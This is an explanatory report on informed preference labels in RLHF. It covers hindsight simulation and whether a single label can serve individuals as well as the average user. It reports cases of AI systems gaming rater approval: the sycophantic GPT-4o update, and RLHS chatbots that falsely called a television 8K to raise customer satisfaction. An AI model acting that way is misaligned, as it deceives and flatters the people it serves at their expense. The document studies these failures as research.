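# Informed preference labels: validity for the average user and for the individual

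## What informed preference labels are and why they are used

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on judgements about which of two responses is better. A preference label records one such judgement. An informed preference label comes from a rater who knows the consequences of each response or has seen them simulated. For example, someone who has learned that a television the assistant recommended lacks a feature they needed will judge the recommendation differently from someone who has only read it. Researchers collect informed labels hoping to get closer to the user's informed preference, which is what that person would prefer for themselves if they knew the relevant facts.

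### How a preference label trains a model

After its first phase of training, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prompts such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, but then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Turning it into an assistant takes more training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of that training that uses preference labels.

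The standard method dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first train the language model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model whose only output is a score for a response. The reward model is usually a copy of the first model with a small extra layer. Finally, developers generate many responses with the language model, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

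The record behind all this is thin. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a researcher who opens a typical dataset sees the prompt, the candidate responses and which one the rater preferred. To get from such records to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response $y_1$ the score $r(x, y_1)$ for prompt $x$, and gives $y_2$ the score $r(x, y_2)$, then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

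$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises the quantity $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset. A reward model that puts the chosen response 3 points ahead pays a penalty of about 0.05 on that pair, and one that puts it 3 points behind pays about 3.05, so the scores move towards whatever the raters chose.

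The formula computes a score from the prompt and the response and has no term for the user, so two users who would disagree about a pair of responses get the same scores.

One variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. The rater can also be a language model, which this report calls a simulated rater and which costs far less than a person. Lambert reports that academic work finds these synthetic labels about as good as human ones, while the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. RLHF is now only part of this later training, and developers put much of their effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference labels remain the main tool where no program can check the answer, which includes most advice.

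### Why first impressions mislead

An immediate label is one the rater gives at the end of the interaction, before its consequences are known. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such judgements are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The reward model cannot correct for this. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), its score represents whatever aspects of the response the rater was using. If raters favour confidence, the model will therefore give confident responses higher scores.

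Random mistakes of this sort would partly cancel out over thousands of labels. The more serious problem is that the response itself can cause the mistake. To judge whether shopping advice was helpful, for example, a rater must predict what the shopper will buy and how the purchase will turn out, and the rater's beliefs about the product come largely from the advice. Overly optimistic advice leads the rater to predict a better outcome and give a better label, and training then makes such advice more common. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) describes this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimises for it.

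Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the ChatGPT model GPT-4o and its replies became markedly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because this is the company's own account and the update changed several things at once, we can't tell from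 it how much of the damage came from the clicks. It does show that asking users whether they like a response can miss the fault for the same reason that the training did.

### Three sources of informed labels

The most direct remedy is to give the rater the facts, such as a specification sheet alongside shopping advice or a reliable reference alongside a medical claim. This helps the rater spot false statements, but the rater still has to work out what the user would have done with the advice and what would have happened as a result.

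Experts already know many of the relevant facts, and often have a sense of how situations tend to turn out. For example, OpenAI reports in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it worked with more than 90 physicians on rubrics for evaluating complex conversations.

The remaining source is the outcome itself. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that collects ratings from people who have had time to act on what they read. A user who has asked a chatbot about travel first rates the conversation straight away on usefulness, accuracy, trustworthiness and a few other scales. When the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the user's email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 182 conversations, 71 of them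 with a follow-up. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most of the changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed the changes more to checking other sources and reconsidering their options than to the passing of time. The drop in trust is what one would expect if first impressions are too favourable, but with only eight participants and a result just under the usual significance threshold (p = 0.045), the size of the effect is very uncertain.

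Real outcomes are also slow to arrive, and when the advice is bad, they harm the person who supplies the label, which is why researchers are interested in simulating them. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, points out that a model acting as judge usually re-reads information the first model already had, whereas a judge who learns how the event turned out has new evidence. A simulated outcome falls somewhere between the two, because it is new to the rater but only as good as the simulator.

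None of these sources helps much if the rater has no preference to inform. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up an answer on the spot from cues in the question. For 18.6% of prompts in the RLHF data they analyzed, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful. An informed label has the same weakness if the rater also improvises their reaction to a known outcome.

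### Hindsight simulation, step by step

Liang and colleagues named their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). Hindsight simulation means showing raters simulated outcomes of an interaction before asking them to judge it. Their main test bed was an imaginary online shop with ten kinds of product, each in three versions. Each version had a price and eight features. The chatbot's instructions listed the features, sometimes with gaps such as "resolution not specified". The customer could not see this list and had to ask the chatbot.

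1. *Interaction.* A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer with an absolute requirement, for instance 8K resolution. It questions a chatbot that runs on a smaller model, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B.
2. *Decision.* The simulated customer reasons about the conversation and then buys option A, B or C, or nothing.
3. *Simulated outcome.* A world model, which in this case is Llama-3.1-70B again, supplies what the customer would find out afterwards. Under "partial hindsight" that covers the consequences of the customer's own choice, such as whether the television they bought has 8K. "Oracle hindsight" gives the rater the full set of information.
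4. *Label.* The simulated customer goes through this with two shops and picks the one whose service was more satisfactory. For comparison, Liang and colleagues also collected immediate labels, for which the simulated customer judges the conversations without seeing any outcome.
5. *Training.* The labels, 10,000 training pairs for each task, go into ordinary RLHF with a reward model, or into DPO.

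The only change from ordinary RLHF is what the rater knows at step 4.

Liang and colleagues defined a "true utility" to measure whether customers ended up better off. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other customer scores the lowest price at which the required feature was available, divided by the price they paid. In one published example, option A is an 8K television at \$1,860, option B costs \$1,010 with no resolution specified, and option C is an 8K television at \$1,438. A customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying C and about 0.77 for buying A. The chatbot trained on immediate labels described B as the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it, while the one trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

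When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate labels with a reward model, satisfaction on the simulated test set reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, so the customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training with partial hindsight gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

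A rater in this scheme knows only what the simulation reveals, and one of the published failures depends on this limit. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the partial-hindsight chatbot presented the \$950 machine as the only one with adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The purchase looked fine in hindsight because the racks were adjustable. Under partial hindsight, the customer never learns about the machines they did not buy, so a label given on that basis would not penalise the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper one.

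### Foresight value and hindsight value

The theory behind the method compares two ways of valuing an interaction. Write $\theta$ for the user's preferences, $s$ for the true state of the world when the conversation ends (does option B have 8K?), and $z$ for the user's state of mind at that point. Let $EU(s, z; \theta)$ be the utility that the user can expect from then on. Foresight value averages this over what the user believes:

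$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big].$$

Hindsight value averages the same quantity over what the world model holds to be likely, $P^W$, given its own information $z^W$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big].$$

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects which television they buy, even if they have been misled. In the first formula, it also determines the probability that the television is the right one, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose the customer leaves the conversation 90% sure that option B has 8K, and buying B is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it does not. The foresight value of the purchase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A world model with the full specification, which shows that B lacks 8K, gives the purchase a value of −1. A poorly informed world model that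 assigns a 50% chance that B has 8K gives it a value of 0. That value is wrong, but the chatbot's wording cannot raise it to 0.8 as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

This is why Liang and colleagues claim that even an inaccurate simulator removes the reward for deception. They tested the claim by using the small chatbot model as its own world model. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large world model, so accuracy helped, but most of the gain over −0.71 did not depend on it.

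They also prove a limit result. Take a rater whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry form, applied to the total reward they see, and show them outcomes $N$ steps into the future. The gap between the difference in value that drives their choice and the one that would drive it if they could see everything is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for an immediate label ($N = 0$) and about 0.05 at 50 steps. A long enough look ahead therefore brings the label as close as one likes to the fully informed one. The guarantee holds for a given $\theta$. It does not cover the use of one person's label for another person whose $\theta$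 is different.

### The human study

The simulated results do not show whether real people would notice any difference. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform, and drew 10 shopping scenarios at random from their test set. In each scenario, 10 people used a chatbot trained on immediate labels (the RLHF chatbot) and 10 used one trained with partial hindsight (the RLHS chatbot). Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

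Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no further information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which determined the regret rate.

| Mean (standard deviation) | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
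|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 (0.94) | 3.69 (1.05) |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 (1.55) | 3.71 (1.10) |
| True utility, −1 to 1 | −0.16 (0.87) | 0.43 (0.60) |
| Regret rate | 0.64 (0.48) | 0.23 (0.42) |

Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly equal. Once they knew what they had bought, the RLHF chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's did not fall. Liang and colleagues also found a significant correlation between a participant's immediate rating and their true utility for the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not for the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47). This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone choosing between kinds of label, because it shows that after the chatbot was trained on first impressions, they were no longer a good measure of how well it had served people.

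This evidence is limited because the purchases were hypothetical, the session took about five minutes, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. The participants judged finished chatbots and supplied none of the training labels. Those labels all came from Llama-3.1-70B, and Liang and colleagues compared that model's choices with people's in a separate check. Still, the differences in hindsight rating and true utility are large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each).

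Another limit is that the experimenters assigned each participant a requirement and scored every purchase with one formula. Someone who would normally give up 8K for a larger screen could not express that preference, because their utility in the study depended on the assigned requirement. So the experiment shows that informed labels correct false beliefs about a product when the experimenter has already decided what the customer wants. Real users decide that for themselves, and Liang and colleagues list among their limitations that people vary in preferences, risk tolerance and expertise, so the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different users.

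Even with the requirement fixed, a regret rate of 0.23 is well above zero, and a mean does not show whether the people with regrets were unlucky or the chatbot served a certain kind of customer badly. Developers face a similar problem when they choose raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts the InstructGPT team with researchers at Anthropic, who chose not to filter their raters by agreement and hoped that variety would bring some wisdom of the crowd. Lambert lists whether disagreement between raters is noise or a signal as an open question. If it is noise, more information should reduce it, and one informed label could serve everybody. If some of it reflects real differences in what people want, those differences will remain however much hindsight people have, and a label could be right for some people and wrong for others.

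## Validity for the average user, for a group and for one person

Suppose someone asks an assistant which television to buy, and both candidate responses are honest. Response 1 recommends a large 4K set, and response 2 recommends a smaller 8K set at the same price. Most people who knew what each set would be like in their home might prefer response 1. People in small flats might mostly prefer response 2, but one of them might prefer response 1 because friends come round to watch football. A label in favour of response 1 is right for the average user, wrong for the average user in a small flat, and right for the person who hosts friends.

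### The three levels

Write $y_{ic}$ for how strongly person $i$ leans towards response 1 in comparison $c$, when they know the consequences and answer on one particular occasion. Negative values mean that they lean towards response 2. The answer has four parts:

$$y_{ic} = \underbrace{\mu_c}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{g_{k(i),c}}_{\text{group}} + \underbrace{p_{ic}}_{\text{personal}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{ic}}_{\text{noise}}$$

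The shared part is the average over all users. The group part is the difference between that average and the average in the person's group, $k(i)$, and the personal part is the difference between the person and their group's average. Noise is whatever would change if the same person answered again, such as a slip or a passing mood. The informed preference excludes noise, so it is $u_{ic} = \mu_c + g_{k(i),c} + p_{ic}$.

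In the television example, the shared part might be +1, the group part for small flats −1.5, and the football fan's personal part +2.

| Level of validity | What the label must match | Television example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | the sign of $\mu_c$ | +1, so response 1 |
| Subgroup | the sign of $\mu_c + g_{k,c}$ | −0.5, so response 2 |
| Individual | the sign of $u_{ic}$ | +1.5, so response 1 |

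These definitions use averages, but researchers often count votes instead, so that the label must match the majority of all users or of the group. The two methods can give different results. If 60% of users prefer response 1 by 1 point and 40% prefer response 2 by 3 points, the majority favours response 1, but the average is −0.6, which favours response 2. Over many comparisons, each kind of validity becomes a percentage. At the population level, it is the share of comparisons on which the label matches the average or majority. At the individual level, it is the share of all user-comparison pairs in which the label matches that user's preference.

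Psychologists who study taste break down ratings in much the same way. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* separates what listeners agree on from what is specific to one listener's reaction to one voice. It sets aside a listener's general tendency to give high or low marks, which may only reflect how they use the scale. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem, because a rater who tends to give high marks would do so for both responses.

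Separating the personal part from noise is harder and generally takes repeated answers. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, judges rated artworks and faces in two sessions, so researchers could distinguish lasting preferences from passing ones. With only one answer per person, an unusual taste looks the same as a careless click. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that an annotator outvoted 2–1 may have a different standard or may have misread the post.

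### The majority-share limit

When users disagree about a comparison, a single label has to be wrong for some of them. Let $q_c$ be the share of users whose informed preference is for response 1. The label agrees with at most the larger of $q_c$ and $1 - q_c$, so over $C$ comparisons

$$\text{agreement with individuals} \;\le\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \max(q_c,\, 1-q_c).$$

If four comparisons have majorities of 95%, 80%, 60% and 55%, labels that always match the majority have perfect population-level validity but agree with individual users only 72.5% of the time on average. Better raters or a better simulator cannot raise that figure, because it depends only on how much the users disagree. A group can fare much worse than the average user. If the 20% who disagree on the second comparison make up an entire group, the label is wrong for every member.

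Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured this limit on datasets in which several people had labelled each item. Developers usually score classifiers against the majority label, so a classifier that always gave that label would get a perfect score. Gordon and colleagues instead scored such a classifier against each person's stable opinion, meaning the label that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times.

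They estimated the noise from questions that the same people had answered twice. If each answer departs from the person's stable opinion with probability $p$, then on a yes-or-no question two answers contradict each other at the rate

$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

If people contradict themselves 18% of the time, for instance, 10% of answers are slips. An observed split of 60–40 becomes 62.5–37.5 after correction, because slips pull the split towards even.

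On a popular dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the ideal classifier scored only 0.73 after this correction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the usual scoring, real models had reached 0.95. For tasks such as object recognition, where people mostly agree, the correction made little difference.

Toxicity judgements are not informed preferences, so the 0.73 figure does not apply to advice. Informed users might also agree with each other more than uninformed users do, because some disagreements come from not knowing the facts. The limit applies to whatever disagreement remains.

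The usual way of preparing data hides how much users disagree. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), work on preference tuning typically assumes that people want the same things and merges their labels before training, for example by majority vote. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the reward model then cannot distinguish a unanimous comparison from an evenly split one. Keeping every vote would partly fix this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting difference in score is $\log\frac{q_c}{1-q_c}$, where $q_c$ is the share of votes for one response. This is about 0.13 for a 16–14 vote and 2.2 for a 27–3 vote. The difference would show how contested the comparison was, but not which users were in the minority.

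### The check on the simulated rater in RLHS

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated rater against people in 10 scenarios drawn at random from their training set. They recruited 30 different people for each scenario. Participants dealt with chatbots from two shops, bought something or left, and then chose the shop they preferred. The shop with more votes counted as the human preference, and the simulated rater chose the same shop in all 10 scenarios.

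Liang and colleagues took a majority vote in order to minimise the effect of individual variability. That is a reasonable way to test population-level validity, but individual variability is exactly what a test of individual-level validity has to measure. Under this rule, a 16–14 vote counts as a full match, just as a unanimous vote does:

| Vote in each of the 10 scenarios | Matches with the majority | Agreement with the 300 individuals |
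|---|---|---|
| 30–0 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 24–6 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| 16–14 | 10 of 10 | 53% |

Liang and colleagues do not give the vote counts, so any of these rows could be the true one, though the last is unlikely. If the wider population were split 16–14 on every scenario, a random panel of 30 would often vote the other way. A simulated rater that always sided with the population's majority would then match all ten panels only about 1% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. With a 60–40 split on every scenario, it would match all ten about 23% of the time. A simulated rater could therefore agree with individuals around 60% of the time, or 95% of the time, and still produce the published result.

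Ten scenarios are also few for a claim about majorities. If the simulated rater's true rate of matching the majority is $m$, the chance of ten matches in a row is $m^{10}$. The exact 95% interval includes every rate for which this chance is at least 2.5%, so its lower end is $0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$. The simulated rater could be wrong about the majority in nearly a third of similar scenarios and still have matched it in all ten. The 300 participants do not narrow this interval, because each scenario yields only one match or mismatch. To raise the lower end to 0.95, Liang and colleagues would have needed about 72 scenarios without a mismatch.

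Liang and colleagues also report that the simulated rater's actions, such as buying an item or leaving the shop, matched people's with 95% accuracy. They do not explain whether this means agreement with each participant, which would be good evidence of individual-level validity, or agreement with the most common action. The figure would fit the second reading, since two shops in each of 10 scenarios make 20 decisions, and matching 19 of them gives 95%.

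It is also unclear whether the study tested informed labels. Its description does not mention showing participants how their purchases turned out before they chose a shop. The published prompt for the simulated rater includes the prices, the requirement and the two conversations, but no outcomes. If neither the participants nor the simulated rater saw outcomes, the 100% match applies to immediate labels.

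### Assigned requirements

Participants in the additional study came from a pool of experienced, highly rated online workers, and they had little to disagree about in the scenarios. The training scenarios, like the main human study, had a fixed requirement and a single utility formula, and the published examples add a wish to pay as little as possible. When the experimenter supplies the preferences, the group and personal parts of $u_{ic}$ are close to zero before anyone votes. The remaining differences are mostly in how people read a conversation and how much they mind a chatbot's manner.

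The published failure case shows what this leaves out. Two dishwashers met the customer's requirement, a built-in one for \$950 and a portable one for \$770. The formula gives a score of 1 for buying the portable machine and 0.81 for the built-in one. Someone fitting a new kitchen might gladly pay the extra \$180, while a tenant who expects to move might not want the built-in machine at any price. A label based on the formula would be right for the tenant but wrong for the person with the new kitchen. Hindsight would not change that, because both already know what they are buying.

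Despite this criticism, fixing the requirement was a sensible simplification for a study of chatbots' false claims. If a customer must have 8K resolution, a chatbot that falsely describes a television as 8K serves them badly, almost regardless of who they are.

The reply is strongest when the shared part is large compared with the differences between people. If informed preferences on a comparison follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\tau_c$, the majority share is $\Phi(|\mu_c|/\tau_c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The majority is 60% when the mean is a quarter of a standard deviation, 84% when it is one standard deviation, and 98% when it is two. A choice between a true and a false statement about a feature that everyone needs is probably near the top of this range, where one label can serve almost everybody. The majority could easily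 be near the bottom when the choice is between two honest recommendations that trade price against convenience.

So a single informed label may be enough for some comparisons and badly inadequate for others, even within the same dataset. The vote counts from the additional study would help show which kind of comparison its scenarios involved. If most of the votes were close to 30–0, the reply would hold for those scenarios.

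### The ecological fallacy

Labels that match the average very well may still match individuals poorly. A classic result in sociology shows why. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations across regions with correlations across people. The percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946 across the country's nine census divisions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

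Divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619. But across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was positive (+0.118), since 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country.

The reason is that regional percentages use only the totals. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents of any race. Those totals would be the same whether none or all of the Black residents were illiterate. The actual number was 4,000, which one can learn only by counting individuals. Statisticians now use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups in this way.

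A check on preference labels can go wrong in the same way, with responses in place of regions. In the invented example below, three informed users rate four responses from 1 to 10, and a reward model scores each response.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| X | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

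The scores have a correlation of 1 with the average ratings, but 0.46 with the twelve individual ratings. For Chloe the correlation is −1, so a label based on these scores picks the response she likes less in all six possible pairs. The labels agree with individuals in 12 of 18 cases, or 67%, which is the majority-share limit when one user in three disagrees. A researcher who compared the scores only with the averages would miss this disagreement. Language models show a milder form of this pattern when they predict survey answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that their predictions correlate at 0.774 with the average answer to each item but are poor at capturing how a given person differs from that average.

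Averages also look more solid than they are as a guide to individuals, because averaging over more people makes the result more repeatable without making the people more alike. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, participants rated the beauty of a large set of images. When the researchers split the ratings into random halves, the average ratings in the two halves correlated at 0.976. Two individual participants correlated at only 0.40 on average, and a few had tastes that ran against other people's. Some of that gap is noise, but not necessarily most of it. The standard formula for the reliability of an average over $n$ raters, when any two of them correlate at $\rho$, is

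$$R = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.40$ and $n = 30$, this gives 0.95. Two separate panels of 30 people would produce almost the same averages even though their members agreed only moderately. A repeatable result from 30 participants per scenario is therefore good evidence about the population but weak evidence about any one participant.

Better predictions for individuals also do not guarantee better predictions for the group. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that giving a model fuller profiles of people improved its predictions for individuals but did not reliably bring the simulated population closer to the real one. Suppose ten people are evenly divided between two responses. A simulator that gets two supporters of each response wrong is 60% accurate and still predicts a 5–5 split, because its errors cancel. A simulator that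 gets only two supporters of response 2 wrong is 80% accurate but predicts a 7–3 split. Simulating more people would not correct this, since the same study found that a larger simulated population reduced random variation but left the bias in place. Developers who need validity for both individuals and groups have to test for both.

Checking labels group by group is a natural compromise, and it can reveal errors that the overall average hides. *Population Fidelity* (2026), which compares language models' survey answers with people's, finds that the models come fairly close to the centre of human opinion but are often worse at reproducing which groups resemble each other and which differ. A model can therefore show about the right amount of difference between groups but place it between the wrong groups.

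A label that is right for a group may still be wrong for many of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured how much group membership helps predict individual labels. They used about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups at random.

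The group layers made no significant difference. For women, the model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 100, was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. Orlikowski and colleagues do not conclude that groups are irrelevant, and other research has found systematic differences between groups. Their baseline already had about 22 labels from each person on average, which may have captured whatever the group could have added. They also tested one attribute at a time, on comments that mostly had no special connection to the groups. For a new user who has given no labels, the group average may still be the best available guess.

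## Differences in what people want and differences in what they get wrong

Two users who disagree about a response may want different things, or one of them may be mistaken about its consequences. A difference in taste would remain even if both knew all the relevant facts, and it can come from their circumstances as well as their likes and dislikes. Bias is the gap between what a person chooses or rates highly and what they would prefer if informed.

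Suppose one shopper would pay \$100 extra for an 8K television and another would pay only \$20 extra. The first may sit close to a large screen and notice the sharper picture every evening. Or perhaps neither would ever notice it, and the first has believed a chatbot's sales pitch. Both explanations fit the same two amounts. Informed labels should preserve the difference in what the shoppers would pay if it comes from where they sit, and remove it if it comes from the sales pitch.

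### What an informed self would want

To say that people can be wrong about their own preferences, we need a standard for what they should prefer. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, takes that standard from the person. He imagines a version of a person A, called A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. On his account, what is good for A is whatever satisfies A+'s wish for what A should seek, if A+ were about to be in A's position.

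Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want him to drink clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Lonnie and Tad want different drinks, but the same drink is good for both, so their disagreement is due to bias. If Lonnie rated advice to drink milk and advice to drink clear fluids after seeing how each would turn out, he would probably agree with Tad.

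Other disagreements would remain after this treatment. What A+ recommends depends on facts about A, including A's existing tastes and ability to acquire new ones, and Railton sees no need to assume that everyone has the same interests. But he expects people to have similar interests to the extent that they and their situations are similar. This gives some support to labels for groups, if their members are alike in the ways that matter to the choice.

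Railton's formulation relies on what A+ would want if they had to live as A, not on what they would enjoy as A+. It is designed to avoid the objection that A+ may be too different from A for A+'s wishes to matter. Someone who loves simple pop songs might find them dull after learning everything about music, but that hardly shows that the songs are bad for them now. Under Railton's formulation, A+ considers which songs they would want to hear if they had A's ears and A's knowledge of music.

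The philosopher Connie Rosati pressed the objection further, arguing that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about (see Norlin's 1995 review of her argument). People's ideals about what kind of person to be can conflict with their present motives, and she argues that an adviser who starts from those motives has no authority over such questions. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, so an informed self would take them into account. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes it harder to find out what a rater's informed self would want, because the rater's ideals may not show up in a choice between two responses.

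Railton also concedes that, in practice, giving someone the information needed to discover their real interests may change their psychology, and so change what one is trying to measure. Hindsight simulation carries the same risk. A rater who has just read a vivid account of an investment going wrong might become more cautious than they would want to be on reflection, even if the account is accurate.

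### Informed people who disagree

People who want very different things usually hold different beliefs too, and Railton observes that their desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. But a study of treatments for throat cancer suggests that some disagreement would remain even if everyone were fully informed.

In *Speech and Survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) compared the two main treatments for an advanced cancer of the larynx. About 60% of patients who had their larynx removed were alive three years later, but they lost normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30% to 40% of patients survived that long. They interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives) about how they valued length of life and keeping their voice. They then used expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome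 by its probability, to work out which treatment suited each person. About 20% of the volunteers would choose radiation.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how people can disagree about treatment while agreeing about the facts. Suppose being alive without normal speech is worth a fraction $q$ of being alive with it, and consider only the chance of surviving three years. Surgery is then worth $0.60q$ and radiation between 0.30 and 0.40. Radiation is better for anyone whose $q$ is below 0.50 if the lower survival rate is right, or below 0.67 if the higher one is. A salesman who talks all day and a retired person who lives quietly could have values of $q$ on opposite sides of the threshold, and a better estimate of survival would not make those values closer.

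A label in favour of surgery would match the majority but be wrong for about one volunteer in five. That is only about seven of the 37 volunteers, so even if they were a random sample, the share in the wider population could be anywhere from about 8% to 35%.

The volunteers may also not have been fully informed. Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982), in a letter also titled *Speech and Survival*, objected that none of the volunteers had the disease, and that a patient's anxiety or depression would affect the decision. Healthy people may also misjudge what life without a voice is like. Some people in both the 20% and the 80% might therefore have been making a mistake rather than expressing a taste.

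Patients also disagreed, which suggests that inexperience was not the only cause of the disagreement. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* reports that 20% of patients would give up some life expectancy to preserve their voice or the quality of life they had before the operation. The two studies asked different questions, so the matching percentages may be a coincidence.

In the same study, 46% of health professionals thought their patients would accept a shorter life to keep their larynx and quality of life. Professionals who know the survival figures can therefore still misjudge what patients want. Similarly, an expert who writes preference labels may correct a user's factual mistakes but also replace the user's taste with a wrong guess about it.

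### Why correcting the average is not enough

Even if everyone had the same tastes, information could improve judgements on average while making many individual judgements worse. Economists have studied this problem for labels that inform shoppers rather than record preferences, such as fuel economy stickers on cars and health warnings on drinks. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that such labels can move purchases in the intended direction and still reduce welfare.

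Their model has three quantities for each shopper. The value $v$ is what the product is really worth to them, the bias $\gamma$ is how much they overestimate that value, and $\tau$ is how much the label changes what they are willing to pay. A shopper buys at price $p$ if

$$v + \gamma + \tau > p.$$

Suppose a pack of drinks costs \$4 and is worth \$3 to someone who overestimates its value by \$2. Without a label, they are willing to pay \$5, so they buy it and lose \$1. A label that lowers their willingness to pay by \$1.50 brings it to \$3.50, so they don't buy it. People differ in both taste ($v$) and bias ($\gamma$), but a shop's sales records reflect only the sum, $v + \gamma$.

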